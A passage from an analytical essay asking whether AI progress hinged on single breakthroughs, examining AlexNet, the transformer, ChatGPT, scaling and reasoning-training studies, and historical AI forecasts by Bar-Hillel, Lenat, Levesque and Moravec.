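| Importance at the time | 770 | 17 | 151 |
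| Machine-learning model | 200 | 27 | 141 |

A random selection of 200 would probably have contained none of the chosen cables, so the model's 27 is much better than chance. That figure may understate its performance, because 83 of its 173 mistakes concerned the same subjects as its correct answers. But the model missed 84% of what historians later wanted. It ranked one cable about a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people near the bottom. The cable was unclassified and looked like routine administration in 1979, but it became significant as attitudes to gay rights changed.

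This only partly supports critics of the foresight claim. A diplomat's cable becomes historic partly because later historians develop new interests, whereas the accuracy required of a ship's clock in 1764 didn't depend on anyone's interests. Engineers also judge a much narrower question than diplomats do. The study's most relevant finding for technology is its rate of false alarms. Of the 770 cables that looked most important in 1979, 753 did not make it into the official record. If inventors are even half as prone to false alarms, a list of gaps that experts named correctly, such as longitude and nitrogen, is little help in judging how far to trust the next gap they name.

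### Models that have read only old texts

Language models offer a new way to ask what people could have foreseen. A model's hindsight comes from the text it was trained on. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* likens an ordinary model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement who cannot forget the war that followed. Varnum et al. (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a modern model to pretend it is 1930 doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge. So several groups have trained models from scratch on old texts alone.

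The largest of these models is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), they measured how hard it was for the model to predict the text of short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The descriptions became harder to predict for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then the difficulty levelled off. New names and vocabulary may explain part of the rise, since unfamiliar wording can make a description hard to predict even if the event itself is not.

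Levine and colleagues also propose testing whether the model can arrive at inventions from just after its cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Chester Carlson's photocopying patent of 1942. This would bear directly on missing pieces, but they report no results. The writer Robin Sloan tried something similar by asking talkie whether electric circuits might correspond to George Boole's logic, a connection that Claude Shannon made in 1937 and that underlies digital computers. The reply was "I think not." Sloan calls this an unfair test because nobody has yet trained talkie to reason through a problem at length.

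A failure like that one is weak evidence about 1930 because these models reproduce little of what was known before their cutoffs, and an engineer of the period would have known far more about helicopters. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on events from a list of 2,344. Talkie could date and explain only 34.5% of the events from before its cutoff, and the paper's own model, TypewriterLM, reached 6.2% at best.

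Success would also be hard to interpret, because later material can leak into a model's training texts. This happened with Talkie, which has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the founding of the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced one leak to library catalogues that date a journal by its first issue, so a volume from the 1960s can be listed as a text from before 1913. Leaks were rare in their tests, affecting at most 0.9% of later events even by a generous standard, but a single leaked article about Sikorsky could spoil the helicopter test.

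## Was deep learning unlocked by a single breakthrough?

Talkie and similar models were built with deep learning, which has its own missing-piece stories. Deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers. Each layer consists of simple units that multiply their inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, add up the results and pass them on. During training, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, and the program changes the weights slightly to reduce that error.

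Popular accounts usually say that deep learning began to work in 2012, when a network now called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin; in 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer; or in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. These events can't all have supplied the last missing piece, but each could still have caused a jump.

### AlexNet's lead

In the ImageNet challenge, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right label was not among a program's five best guesses. The best entry had an error of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, reached 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

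By AI Impacts' measure, this is a small discontinuity. The best error had fallen by 2.4 points the year before. At that rate, a further fall of 10.5 points would have taken about 4.4 years, but it took one, so the discontinuity is about 3.4 years. This estimate is rough because the contest had only two earlier annual results from which to calculate a trend. AI Impacts also examined the contest and found no jump of ten years or more.

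The pace of improvement changed more clearly. In the year before AlexNet, the best error rate fell by about 9% in relative terms. After AlexNet, most entrants switched to the same kind of network, and the best error rate fell to 3.6% by 2015, an average relative drop of about 38% a year.

### Taking AlexNet apart

AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a whole image. It had eight layers of adjustable weights, about 60 million in total. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported several ablations in their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Ablations are tests that remove or change one part to see how much worse the results get. Some of them measured top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's best guess was wrong.

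| Part | What it does | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function (ReLU) | Passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero | A smaller network learned six times faster |
| Second graphics processor | Makes room for a larger network | Top-5 error 1.2 points lower |
| Depth | More layers of filters | Removing a middle layer raised top-1 error by about 2 points |
| Dropout | Switches off random units during training | Substantial overfitting without it; no figure |
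| Normalisation | Makes neighbouring filters compete | Top-5 error 1.2 points lower |
| Averaging five networks | Cancels some of their mistakes | Top-5 error 1.8 points lower |
| Two more networks, pre-trained on extra images | Adds further opinions to the average | Top-5 error about 1.1 points lower |

(Overfitting means memorising the training examples without learning anything that works on new ones.)

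A single network had an error of 18.2%, so averaging several networks' predictions and training on extra images supplied 2.9 of the 10.9 points between AlexNet and the runner-up, or more than a quarter. No single part whose effect was measured comes close to explaining the other eight points. The effects also can't be added together, just as they couldn't be for the imaginary five-part machine.

The activation function mattered mainly because it made training faster. AlexNet took five or six days to train. If the sixfold difference held for the full network, each attempt with the older function would have taken about a month, and the researchers needed many attempts.

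At least one of the parts turned out to be unnecessary. In 2014 Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman found that the normalisation step did not improve their own, deeper networks.

ImageNet can't explain the gap by itself, because the runner-up used it too. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues had built the dataset with the help of online workers, and from 2010 the contest gave every entrant about 1.2 million labelled photographs. But AlexNet had 60 million weights and would have memorised a much smaller collection, so it needed ImageNet more than its rivals did.

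Graphics processors, chips that carry out many multiplications at once, weren't new to the field either. Dan Cireşan and colleagues at the Swiss institute IDSIA had been training networks on them since 2010. Their 2011 convolutional networks ran 10 to 60 times faster on a graphics processor than on an ordinary processor. In a contest to recognise German traffic signs that year, their networks had an error rate of 0.54%, against 1.16% for people and 1.69% for the best rival program. Krizhevsky and colleagues cited this group's work.

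By 2011, researchers had already combined deep convolutional networks with graphics processors and beaten both people and other programs at recognizing traffic signs. That contest had 43 categories and about 39,000 training images, and its best programs were already nearly perfect. ImageNet was much harder, and established methods were failing on it a quarter of the time. That may be why the later ImageNet result persuaded many more researchers to switch to deep networks.

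Older networks lacked modern training techniques as well as faster chips and more data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. He kept its size but used modern training techniques, and the error rate fell by 60%. Progress continued after AlexNet, and by 2019 researchers could match its accuracy with one forty-fourth of the computation.

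### What was new in the transformer?

Before 2017, most translation programs used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. The most successful type was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. One network compressed the whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, losing much of the information in long sentences, and a second network produced the translation from that list.

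Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio dealt with this in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). They let the second network look back at every word of the original and learn which ones to concentrate on at each step, a technique called attention. On English-to-French translation, it raised their system's score from 17.8 to 26.8 BLEU. (BLEU measures overlap with human translations, on a scale up to 100.)

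Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, began from the fact that the best translation systems already used attention. They removed the recurrence and kept the attention. In the transformer, the network computes three lists of numbers for each word: a query, a key and a value. It compares each word's query with every key, converts the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

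attention = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and softmax converts the scores into weights. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing so large that one word gets nearly all the weight.

A recurrent network has to process words one at a time, while a transformer can process them all at once during training, which suits graphics processors. *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, calls the absence of recurrence and convolution the most impressive thing about the design. But the transformer had other components too. *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019) lists several attention operations running side by side, a code for each word's position, and two devices that help deep networks train, residual connections and normalisation. The last two came from work published in 2015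 and 2016.

The transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, more than two points above the previous best, and needed much less training time. In the 2017 ablations, using one attention operation instead of eight lowered the BLEU score by 0.9 points, while leaving out dropout, a technique AlexNet had used five years earlier, lowered it by 1.2.

Judged by translation scores alone, attention in 2014 looks like a bigger step than the transformer in 2017, although the languages and tests differed. Others had also noticed that recurrence was holding systems back, and a month before the transformer paper, a group at Facebook published a translation system that used convolution instead. The transformer paper lists its eight contributors as equals in random order, which doesn't fit the story of a lone heroic inventor.

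### The three parts of ChatGPT

ChatGPT combined a language model, training on human feedback, and a free website where anyone could talk to the model. OpenAI developed the model from GPT-3, which it had released to selected programmers in 2020.

Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the feedback training in early 2022, under the name InstructGPT. It had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them.
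2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model practised on more requests and changed its weights to earn higher scores from the second network. This is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward.

People preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained in these stages to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This is good evidence for a single large step, at least in how useful people found the answers. But the feedback training made the models slightly worse on some standard language tests.

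*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists human feedback among the changes that are important but "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". OpenAI's comparison suggests that it can be quantified, since people rated the answers of a small model trained with human feedback at least as highly as those of a model more than a hundred times its size. That figure applies only to people's preferences on the kinds of request that OpenAI's customers made, and would be very different for a test of factual knowledge.

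OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default for paying programmers in January 2022, and the general public hardly noticed. It released ChatGPT on 30 November, and a million people were using it within five days. Members of the ChatGPT team told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that much the same models had been available for almost a year. If so, the jump was in the number of users rather than in the models, much as sales of the imaginary five-part machine took off when its performance passed a threshold.

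A chat window was of little use without a model that people wanted to talk to, so it was not the single missing piece. Meta had released a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, to the American public that August. It was about as large as GPT-3, but it attracted mostly mockery.

The field kept changing after each of these events. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists four dominant approaches between 2018 and 2026. Researchers first trained a separate version of a model for each task, then gave large general models a few examples, then trained models with instructions and human feedback, and finally turned to reasoning models and agents that use tools.

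### Schmidhuber's objections

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-invented the LSTM and worked with Cireşan on the 2011 networks, has argued for years that the field credits the wrong people. In his account, Alexey Ivakhnenko was training deep networks in Ukraine in the 1960s, and Shun-ichi Amari published learning methods in Japan soon afterwards. Seppo Linnainmaa described the mathematics of backpropagation in 1970, and Kunihiko Fukushima built a convolutional network in 1979. Schmidhuber also traces the transformer to his work on "fast weights" in the early 1990s. In 2021 he and two colleagues showed that this method is mathematically equivalent to a simplified transformer without the softmax.

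Hinton answered some of this in 2020, after Schmidhuber criticised another of his prizes. He said he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, and admitted that his early papers had failed to cite previous inventors because he and his co-authors did not know about them. He claimed instead to have shown clearly that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, and said that this made it popular.

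The dispute grew in October 2024, when Hinton and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with ..." (Scientific American, *Nobel Prize in Physics Awarded for Breakthroughs in Machine Learning*, 2024). Hopfield had designed a network that recalls a whole pattern from a fragment. Hinton had helped develop the Boltzmann machine, a related network that learns from examples.

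Schmidhuber called the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" and repeated this in March 2025 beneath a mailing-list announcement of a debate about the prize, Bradford's *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025). According to the statement reposted in Ciavarella's *Plagiarism in Nobel prize award on Artificial intelligence?*, Hopfield and Hinton republished methods by Ivakhnenko and Amari without citing them and did not correct this in later surveys.

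Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of deep learning, is also unhappy with the award. In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, he argues that Paul Werbos has priority for applying backpropagation to neural networks, and that others don't gain priority by being better at marketing. Schmidhuber wrote to Marcus that there was plenty of work before Werbos too. Marcus also quotes Steve Hanson, a long-standing defender of Hinton, who agreed that the Nobel committee did not know the field's history very well.

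On the other side, Physics World's *AI enters the fold with the 2024 Nobel prize for physics* argues that Hopfield's and Hinton's networks paved the way for today's AI. It quotes the science writer Anil Ananthaswamy, who calls Hinton's contributions "immense".

Accusing someone of plagiarism means claiming that they knew of earlier work and concealed it, and similar mathematics can't prove that. The Project Hindsight teams counted an earlier idea only if somebody actually drew on it. The LSTM and Cireşan's networks meet that standard easily, since the transformer and AlexNet papers cite them, but the fast weights of the 1990s do not appear in the transformer paper. Schmidhuber could fairly reply that he is complaining about exactly this kind of missing citation.

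The rule that credit goes to the last step is also hard to reconcile with Hinton's Nobel Prize. Hinton used a simplified Boltzmann machine for unsupervised pre-training in 2006, but AlexNet, the transformer and ChatGPT don't use Boltzmann machines. The prize therefore rewarded early steps whose link to the later successes was mostly indirect.

Even if Schmidhuber is right about every date, his history affects only the claim about who deserves credit. If the main ideas existed by 1991, something else must explain why they took another twenty years to work well. Schmidhuber himself says that computing was far too expensive.

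### A first estimate of the transformer's share

Ho and colleagues tried to measure progress in algorithms separately from growth in computing power. They used the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computation the old method needs to match the new one. A gain of two means the new method performs as well with half the computation.

They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, and fitted a formula in which the prediction error depends on the number of weights, N, and the amount of training text, D:

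error = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Ho and colleagues represented better algorithms by letting each weight and each word of text count for more every year, at a steady exponential rate. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a gain of about 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023. Developers also increased the computation they used about a millionfold. Using Shapley values, Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets and 5% to 40% to algorithms.

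The transformer had a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7. In multiplicative terms, that is about a fifth of all the algorithmic progress in the period, or nearly two years' worth. This is a large share for one paper, but most of the progress came from other sources.

Ho and colleagues acknowledged that their method couldn't reliably value specific innovations or separate better algorithms from better data, and that their dataset contained no direct observation of a gain as large as 22,000. They also acknowledged that the method assumed smooth progress. When they allowed the pace to change once, they found a pronounced acceleration if they split the data at the start of 2017, but little if they split it at other dates.

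### An advantage that grows with the budget

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the best-known improvements of the period, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Their effects also overlapped, so the measured combined gain over an LSTM was 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate effects.

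Something was missing from a total of 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues found most of it by training models of different sizes. The part of the error that training can remove fell as a power of the computation used:

- Transformer: error ∝ computation^−0.093
- LSTM: error ∝ computation^−0.067

The seemingly small difference between the exponents compounds as computation increases. To match what a transformer gains from ten times more computation, an LSTM needs about 24 times more (10^(0.093/0.067)), so the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its budget. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolation gives an advantage of about 77 times at 2017 budgets and a few hundred times at 2023 budgets.

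| Source of the gain, at 2023 budgets | Compute-equivalent gain | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | Yes |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6 | Treated as no |
| Total | About 3,360 | |

(The second row refers to DeepMind's 2022 finding, known as Chinchilla, that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on.)

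By this estimate, the transformer accounted for 72% of the algorithmic progress in multiplicative terms, compared with a fifth in the earlier study. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress was more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. This is the most favourable evidence on deep learning for the missing-piece view.

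How large the jump was in 2017 still depends on the trend. At Ho and colleagues' average pace, a gain of 77 is about four and a half years of progress. But their average includes the transformer. At the pace of the smaller changes in the table, which together gave a gain of 2.6 in eleven years, 77 would be about fifty years' worth. AI Impacts would call that a moderate discontinuity. (Neither pace is a proper measurement of the years before 2017.)

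Much of the benefit also came later. Someone using a transformer in 2017 did not get the advantage it has at 2023 budgets, because nobody had yet spent that much. A single invention can therefore account for years of steady improvement as budgets grow, and on a chart that improvement could look like a series of separate discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues add that such a method may look unimpressive in a small experiment, or even worse than the existing method. This weakens the foresight claim, since researchers usually rely on small experiments to decide which ideas to pursue.

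These estimates are uncertain because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights and the extrapolation covers several powers of ten. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% could put the total gain anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curve still matches the measured results. Researchers have also put less effort into tuning large LSTMs than transformers, so the comparison may overstate the transformer's advantage. But under all of these variations, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the measured progress.

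Anson Ho, who led the earlier study, largely accepts the criticism. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he says existing estimates, including his own, were misleading because they left out data quality and dependence on scale. He finds the new experiments persuasive but calls the extrapolation heroic.

Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word, may be another large step. Gundlach and colleagues assigned them a fixed gain of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that estimated the gain at 7 and at 20 for large budgets, where it was still growing. If either estimate is right, progress came from a few large changes, and the transformer's share was less than 72%.

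### Or was it the data?

The transformer doesn't account for the progress made after everyone had adopted it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models using recipes from 2019 to 2025 on public text collections from the same years. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Better text collections improved the models as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute would have, while better recipes were equivalent to only a 3.7-fold increase. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so a new recipe generally didn't need a particular text collection to work.

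The data improved largely through better filtering. The 2019 collection held web pages that enough Reddit users had recommended, while the 2025 one used a trained classifier to choose useful text from the whole web. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes a similar case. It suggests that an old model such as Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008 than the newer Qwen3, which was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code. Few people would want to measure that knowledge, so the newer model looks better on the tests people use.

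This doesn't contradict the result for the transformer, since every recipe that Patel and Han tested already used one. Their budgets were also small. They point out that much of the work on models has gone into keeping large training runs from failing, a benefit that small experiments can't measure, and that careful filtering may matter less for large models. Even so, hundreds of small decisions about which web pages to keep are hard to turn into a story about one missing piece.

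### Reasoning training

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely available "reasoning model", which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. Forethought thinks this kind of training, on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, probably caused the largest single leap in AI performance of the last few years.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the improvement from reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They found that OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining to match o1 on a test of difficult science questions. Across several models and tests, the gain was around tenfold, with individual estimates ranging from 1 to 100. That is plausibly more than the transformer's gain in the 2024 study. About a tenth of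 the tests showed essentially no improvement.

A reasoning model does better partly because it has learned to reason and partly because it writes far more before answering. Ho and Berg attribute about half of the improvement to each. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord noticed that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about twice as much as its predecessor even with the reasoning feature switched off, so he compared the two models at equal answer lengths.

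| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| School competition mathematics (MATH level 5) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| Harder competition mathematics (Mock AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

These shares matter a lot for costs, because longer reasoning adds to the expense of every use of the model. They are less useful for deciding which part was missing. Training taught the model to use reasoning up to thirty times as long, so the gain in the third column needed both the training and the longer reasoning. Ord's analysis also assumes that the newer Claude model was built from the older one, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

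Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that developers need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the improvement from 100 times more reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate rests on a few points from charts with unlabelled axes, and that a better training algorithm can more than double the slope of the reinforcement learning curve. It also points out that reinforcement learning has made some tasks possible that earlier models could not do however long they reasoned.

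If reasoning training was a large step, it should appear in general measures of progress. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models improved by about 8 points a year on its combined index before April 2024, and by about 15 a year afterwards. That turning point, which can only be estimated roughly, comes five months before o1. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration in three measures focused on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. It found no acceleration in a fourth measure, in which models had few attempts and no tools. So this was mainly a change in the rate of progress, like the one after AlexNet, and it may not extend to every kind of task.

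Reasoning training also depends heavily on the training that comes before it. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested each stage separately under controlled conditions. Reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities only on problems slightly harder than those in its pretraining data, and did nothing for problems that were already familiar or far too hard. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which used chess as its main test, found that the more pretraining a model had, the faster reinforcement learning improved it.

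A short run of reinforcement learning may mostly teach a model how to present its answers. In an experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), about 86% of the change inside the model happened in the first 50 steps and mainly concerned the format of its answers. Continuing for 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 30% to 41%, a real but modest gain in reasoning.

According to Forethought, a weak model benefits so little because reinforcement learning can only reward successes, which means the model must already succeed occasionally. A researcher who had tried the same method on the language models of 2019 could reasonably have concluded that it didn't work.

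## Have bottlenecks named in advance turned out to be decisive in AI?

AI researchers have published claims about what their machines lack since at least 1960, so we can compare their predictions with what happened. In some cases, the missing part they named was later developed and proved decisive. In others, machines gained the expected ability in another way, or the question is still open.

### A toy box in a pen

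The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had worked on machine translation since the early 1950s and had come to doubt its main goal, fully automatic translation as good as a human translator's. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) rested much of its case on one sentence, "The box was in the pen." In the story around it, a boy called John has been looking for his toy box. Readers know that the pen is a playpen because a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. A computer of 1960 had no information about the sizes of boxes and pens, and no dictionary would supply it.

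Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the machine this knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". The number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. For example, someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

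Bar-Hillel also rejected a more optimistic idea from Warren Weaver, a mathematician whose 1949 memorandum had helped start the field. Weaver suggested that a program could determine a word's meaning from enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel thought this was true only for intelligent readers, who also use their own knowledge.

Partial success could mislead people about how much work was left. Suppose a twenty-word Russian sentence has tens of thousands of possible English renderings, and a program cuts them to about eighty. The program has eliminated over 99% of the renderings, but four words could still have three possible meanings each (3⁴ = 81), which would leave a fifth of the sentence undecided. Bar-Hillel expected the last part of the job to take many times the effort of the rest, with a few percent that no one could do. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and wrote that even for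 scientific texts, automatic translation "will never approach" the quality of qualified human translators.

The diagnosis was right, but the "never" was wrong. Language models now choose the playpen without difficulty, and they have something like encyclopedic knowledge, which they acquired by learning to predict words in enormous amounts of text, not from people typing it in. In a 2018 lecture, quoted in an excerpt from a book by Robert Wright in Fortune (2026), Geoffrey Hinton said that it works better to start with a system that has "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever", and that such a system ends up with a lot of linguistic knowledge that people did not put there.

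Weaver was therefore closer to right than Bar-Hillel allowed, since models learn from the words around each word. Bar-Hillel was still correct that John's story doesn't contain the answer, but a model can use what it has learned from millions of other sentences about boxes and pens. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the paper to which the demonstration was an appendix, has a section against the "overestimation of statistics", but models eventually acquired the missing knowledge through statistics.

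Bar-Hillel's practical advice, though, was to build tools for human translators instead of waiting for full automation. A translation agency that followed it in 1960 would have lost nothing for several decades.

### Thirty million facts

In the 1970s Edward Feigenbaum and others at Stanford built expert systems, programs that answered specialist questions by applying hundreds of rules. Somebody had to interview experts and write the rules down, which took months. By the end of the decade Feigenbaum was calling this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

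Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, proposed a seemingly unrealistic way to remove the bottleneck of missing common sense, which was to write it down by hand. They would include facts so obvious that an encyclopedia leaves them out, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. They argued that expert systems were brittle because they had no general knowledge to fall back on when their specialist rules ran out. They also thought that machine learning and language understanding had failed to scale up for lack of the same knowledge. People learn new things by comparing them with things they already know, so a program that knew very little could learn very little.

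Writing knowledge in Cyc's language was laborious. Lenat and colleagues counted six possible meanings of the sentence "Grebes have small wings", including that the wings are short in absolute terms, short compared with those of most water birds, or short for the size of the grebe's body. They gave each meaning its own representation in the language.

The plan was for Cyc to start learning by reading once it had a critical mass of hand-written facts. Lenat (1995) recalled that this second stage was supposed to begin in the mid-1990s, and that the team started in 1984 "knowing we had little chance of success". MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described Cyc as finally ready after 31 years. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, counts about 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and reports that the breakthrough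 Lenat repeatedly predicted never came.

People supplied much of the knowledge that Lenat and colleagues had named as the bottleneck, using the method they proposed, but the promised take-off did not follow. The abilities Lenat wanted came instead from language models, which reversed his plan by learning first and acquiring knowledge as a result. Lenat and colleagues were partly right that knowing more makes it easier to learn, since reasoning training depends heavily on what a model has already learned.

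A defender of Cyc could say that 30 million facts were too few to reach critical mass. Outsiders can't easily rule this out because the company behind Cyc was secretive, which Liu thinks made matters worse. But Lenat never had to name a number of facts at which failure would count against the prediction, and without one, no result could refute it.

### The trophy and the suitcase

Around 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed a test for common sense that would be hard to pass by trickery. It consists of pairs of sentences like these:

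- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Levesque called such pairs Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who published an example in 1972. Because the two sentences differ by only one word, a program can't get both right by noticing which noun usually comes first, and Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern expected success to require knowledge and reasoning.

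At a contest in 2016, the best program got 58% right, not much better than guessing. By 2019 a language model had reached about 90% on the standard set of 273 questions, after training on tens of thousands of similar sentences written by online workers.

So the ability came by another route, if it came at all. Davis and Morgenstern later agreed that the test had been beaten, though they did not agree that anyone had solved common sense. Their view was reasonable for a program trained on one type of puzzle, but it is much less convincing for current models, which work out what pronouns refer to in ordinary conversation and in documents nobody prepared for them. A test written down in advance is still better than an undefined critical mass, because everybody can see when a program has passed it.

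### One layer at a time

For about six years after 2006, many researchers believed they knew what deep networks needed. In deep networks, the error signal from backpropagation tended to fade before it reached the early layers. With the S-shaped activation function then in common use, each layer passes on at most a quarter of the signal, before the weights enlarge or shrink it. After ten layers that leaves about a millionth:

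0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.000001

Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh avoided the problem by training one layer at a time without labels. The first layer learned to model the raw images, the second the output of the first, and so on. They then adjusted the whole network, whose early layers already contained something useful. Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal soon reported similar benefits. Unsupervised pre-training (training on unlabelled data before the main task) looked like the part that earlier deep networks had lacked.

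Other groups soon trained deep networks without unsupervised pre-training. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues used ordinary backpropagation on graphics processors to train networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding slightly distorted copies of the digits as extra examples. Their error rate was 0.35%. In 2011 Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio found that networks with the ReLU activation function, which passes positive inputs on unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, did about as well without pre-training as with it when they had plenty of labelled data. AlexNet did not use pre-training in 2012, and researchers working on labelled images largely dropped it.

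Layer-by-layer training compensated for poor activation functions, poor starting weights, inadequate processors and a shortage of labeled data. It became largely unnecessary once these improved. A historian writing in 2009 could have called it the missing piece with good evidence.

The prediction held up better outside vision. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they had left out unsupervised pre-training "even though we expect that it will help", especially if computing power grew faster than the supply of labelled data. This happened in language, where from 2018 developers pre-trained whole networks on unlabelled text, training all layers together. Nearly every language model since has depended on such pre-training. Learning from unlabelled data was decisive there, although the layer-by-layer procedure that had made the idea famous fell out of use.

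### A forecast about hardware

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued from the 1970s that AI lacked computing power more than it lacked ideas. In a 1998 paper he estimated that matching the human brain would take about 100 trillion instructions a second, and predicted that cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s. In 2022 a graphics card costing about $1,600 could do roughly 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second. The units are not quite the same, and nobody knows how much computation a brain does, but the hardware forecast seems accurate.

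Moravec also forecast what would matter, claiming that AI programs improved at about the pace at which researchers got faster machines. Ho and colleagues found that most of the improvement in language models came from scale, which fits his claim well, although scale included larger datasets and researchers still had to invent the transformer. Faster machines are the clearest case of a bottleneck that was named early and then proved decisive.

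The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists Moravec among the failures because in 1988 he also expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. It is defensible to grade him as either a success or a failure, since he chose the right component but set the date too early.

But Moravec's success doesn't fit missing-piece stories well, because computing power grew every year rather than arriving all at once, so people who bet on it were betting on a trend.

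### What 170 experts expected

A survey is better evidence of what ordinary experts thought than famous predictions, which come from people who were unusually confident or quotable. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote to about 550 people between November 2012 and May 2013 and got 170 replies. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose as many as they liked.

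| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| The study of human thinking (cognitive science) | 47.9% |
| Cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms found by studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with a body | 34.9% |
| Methods nobody knew of at the time | 32.5% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| No method at all | 17.8% |

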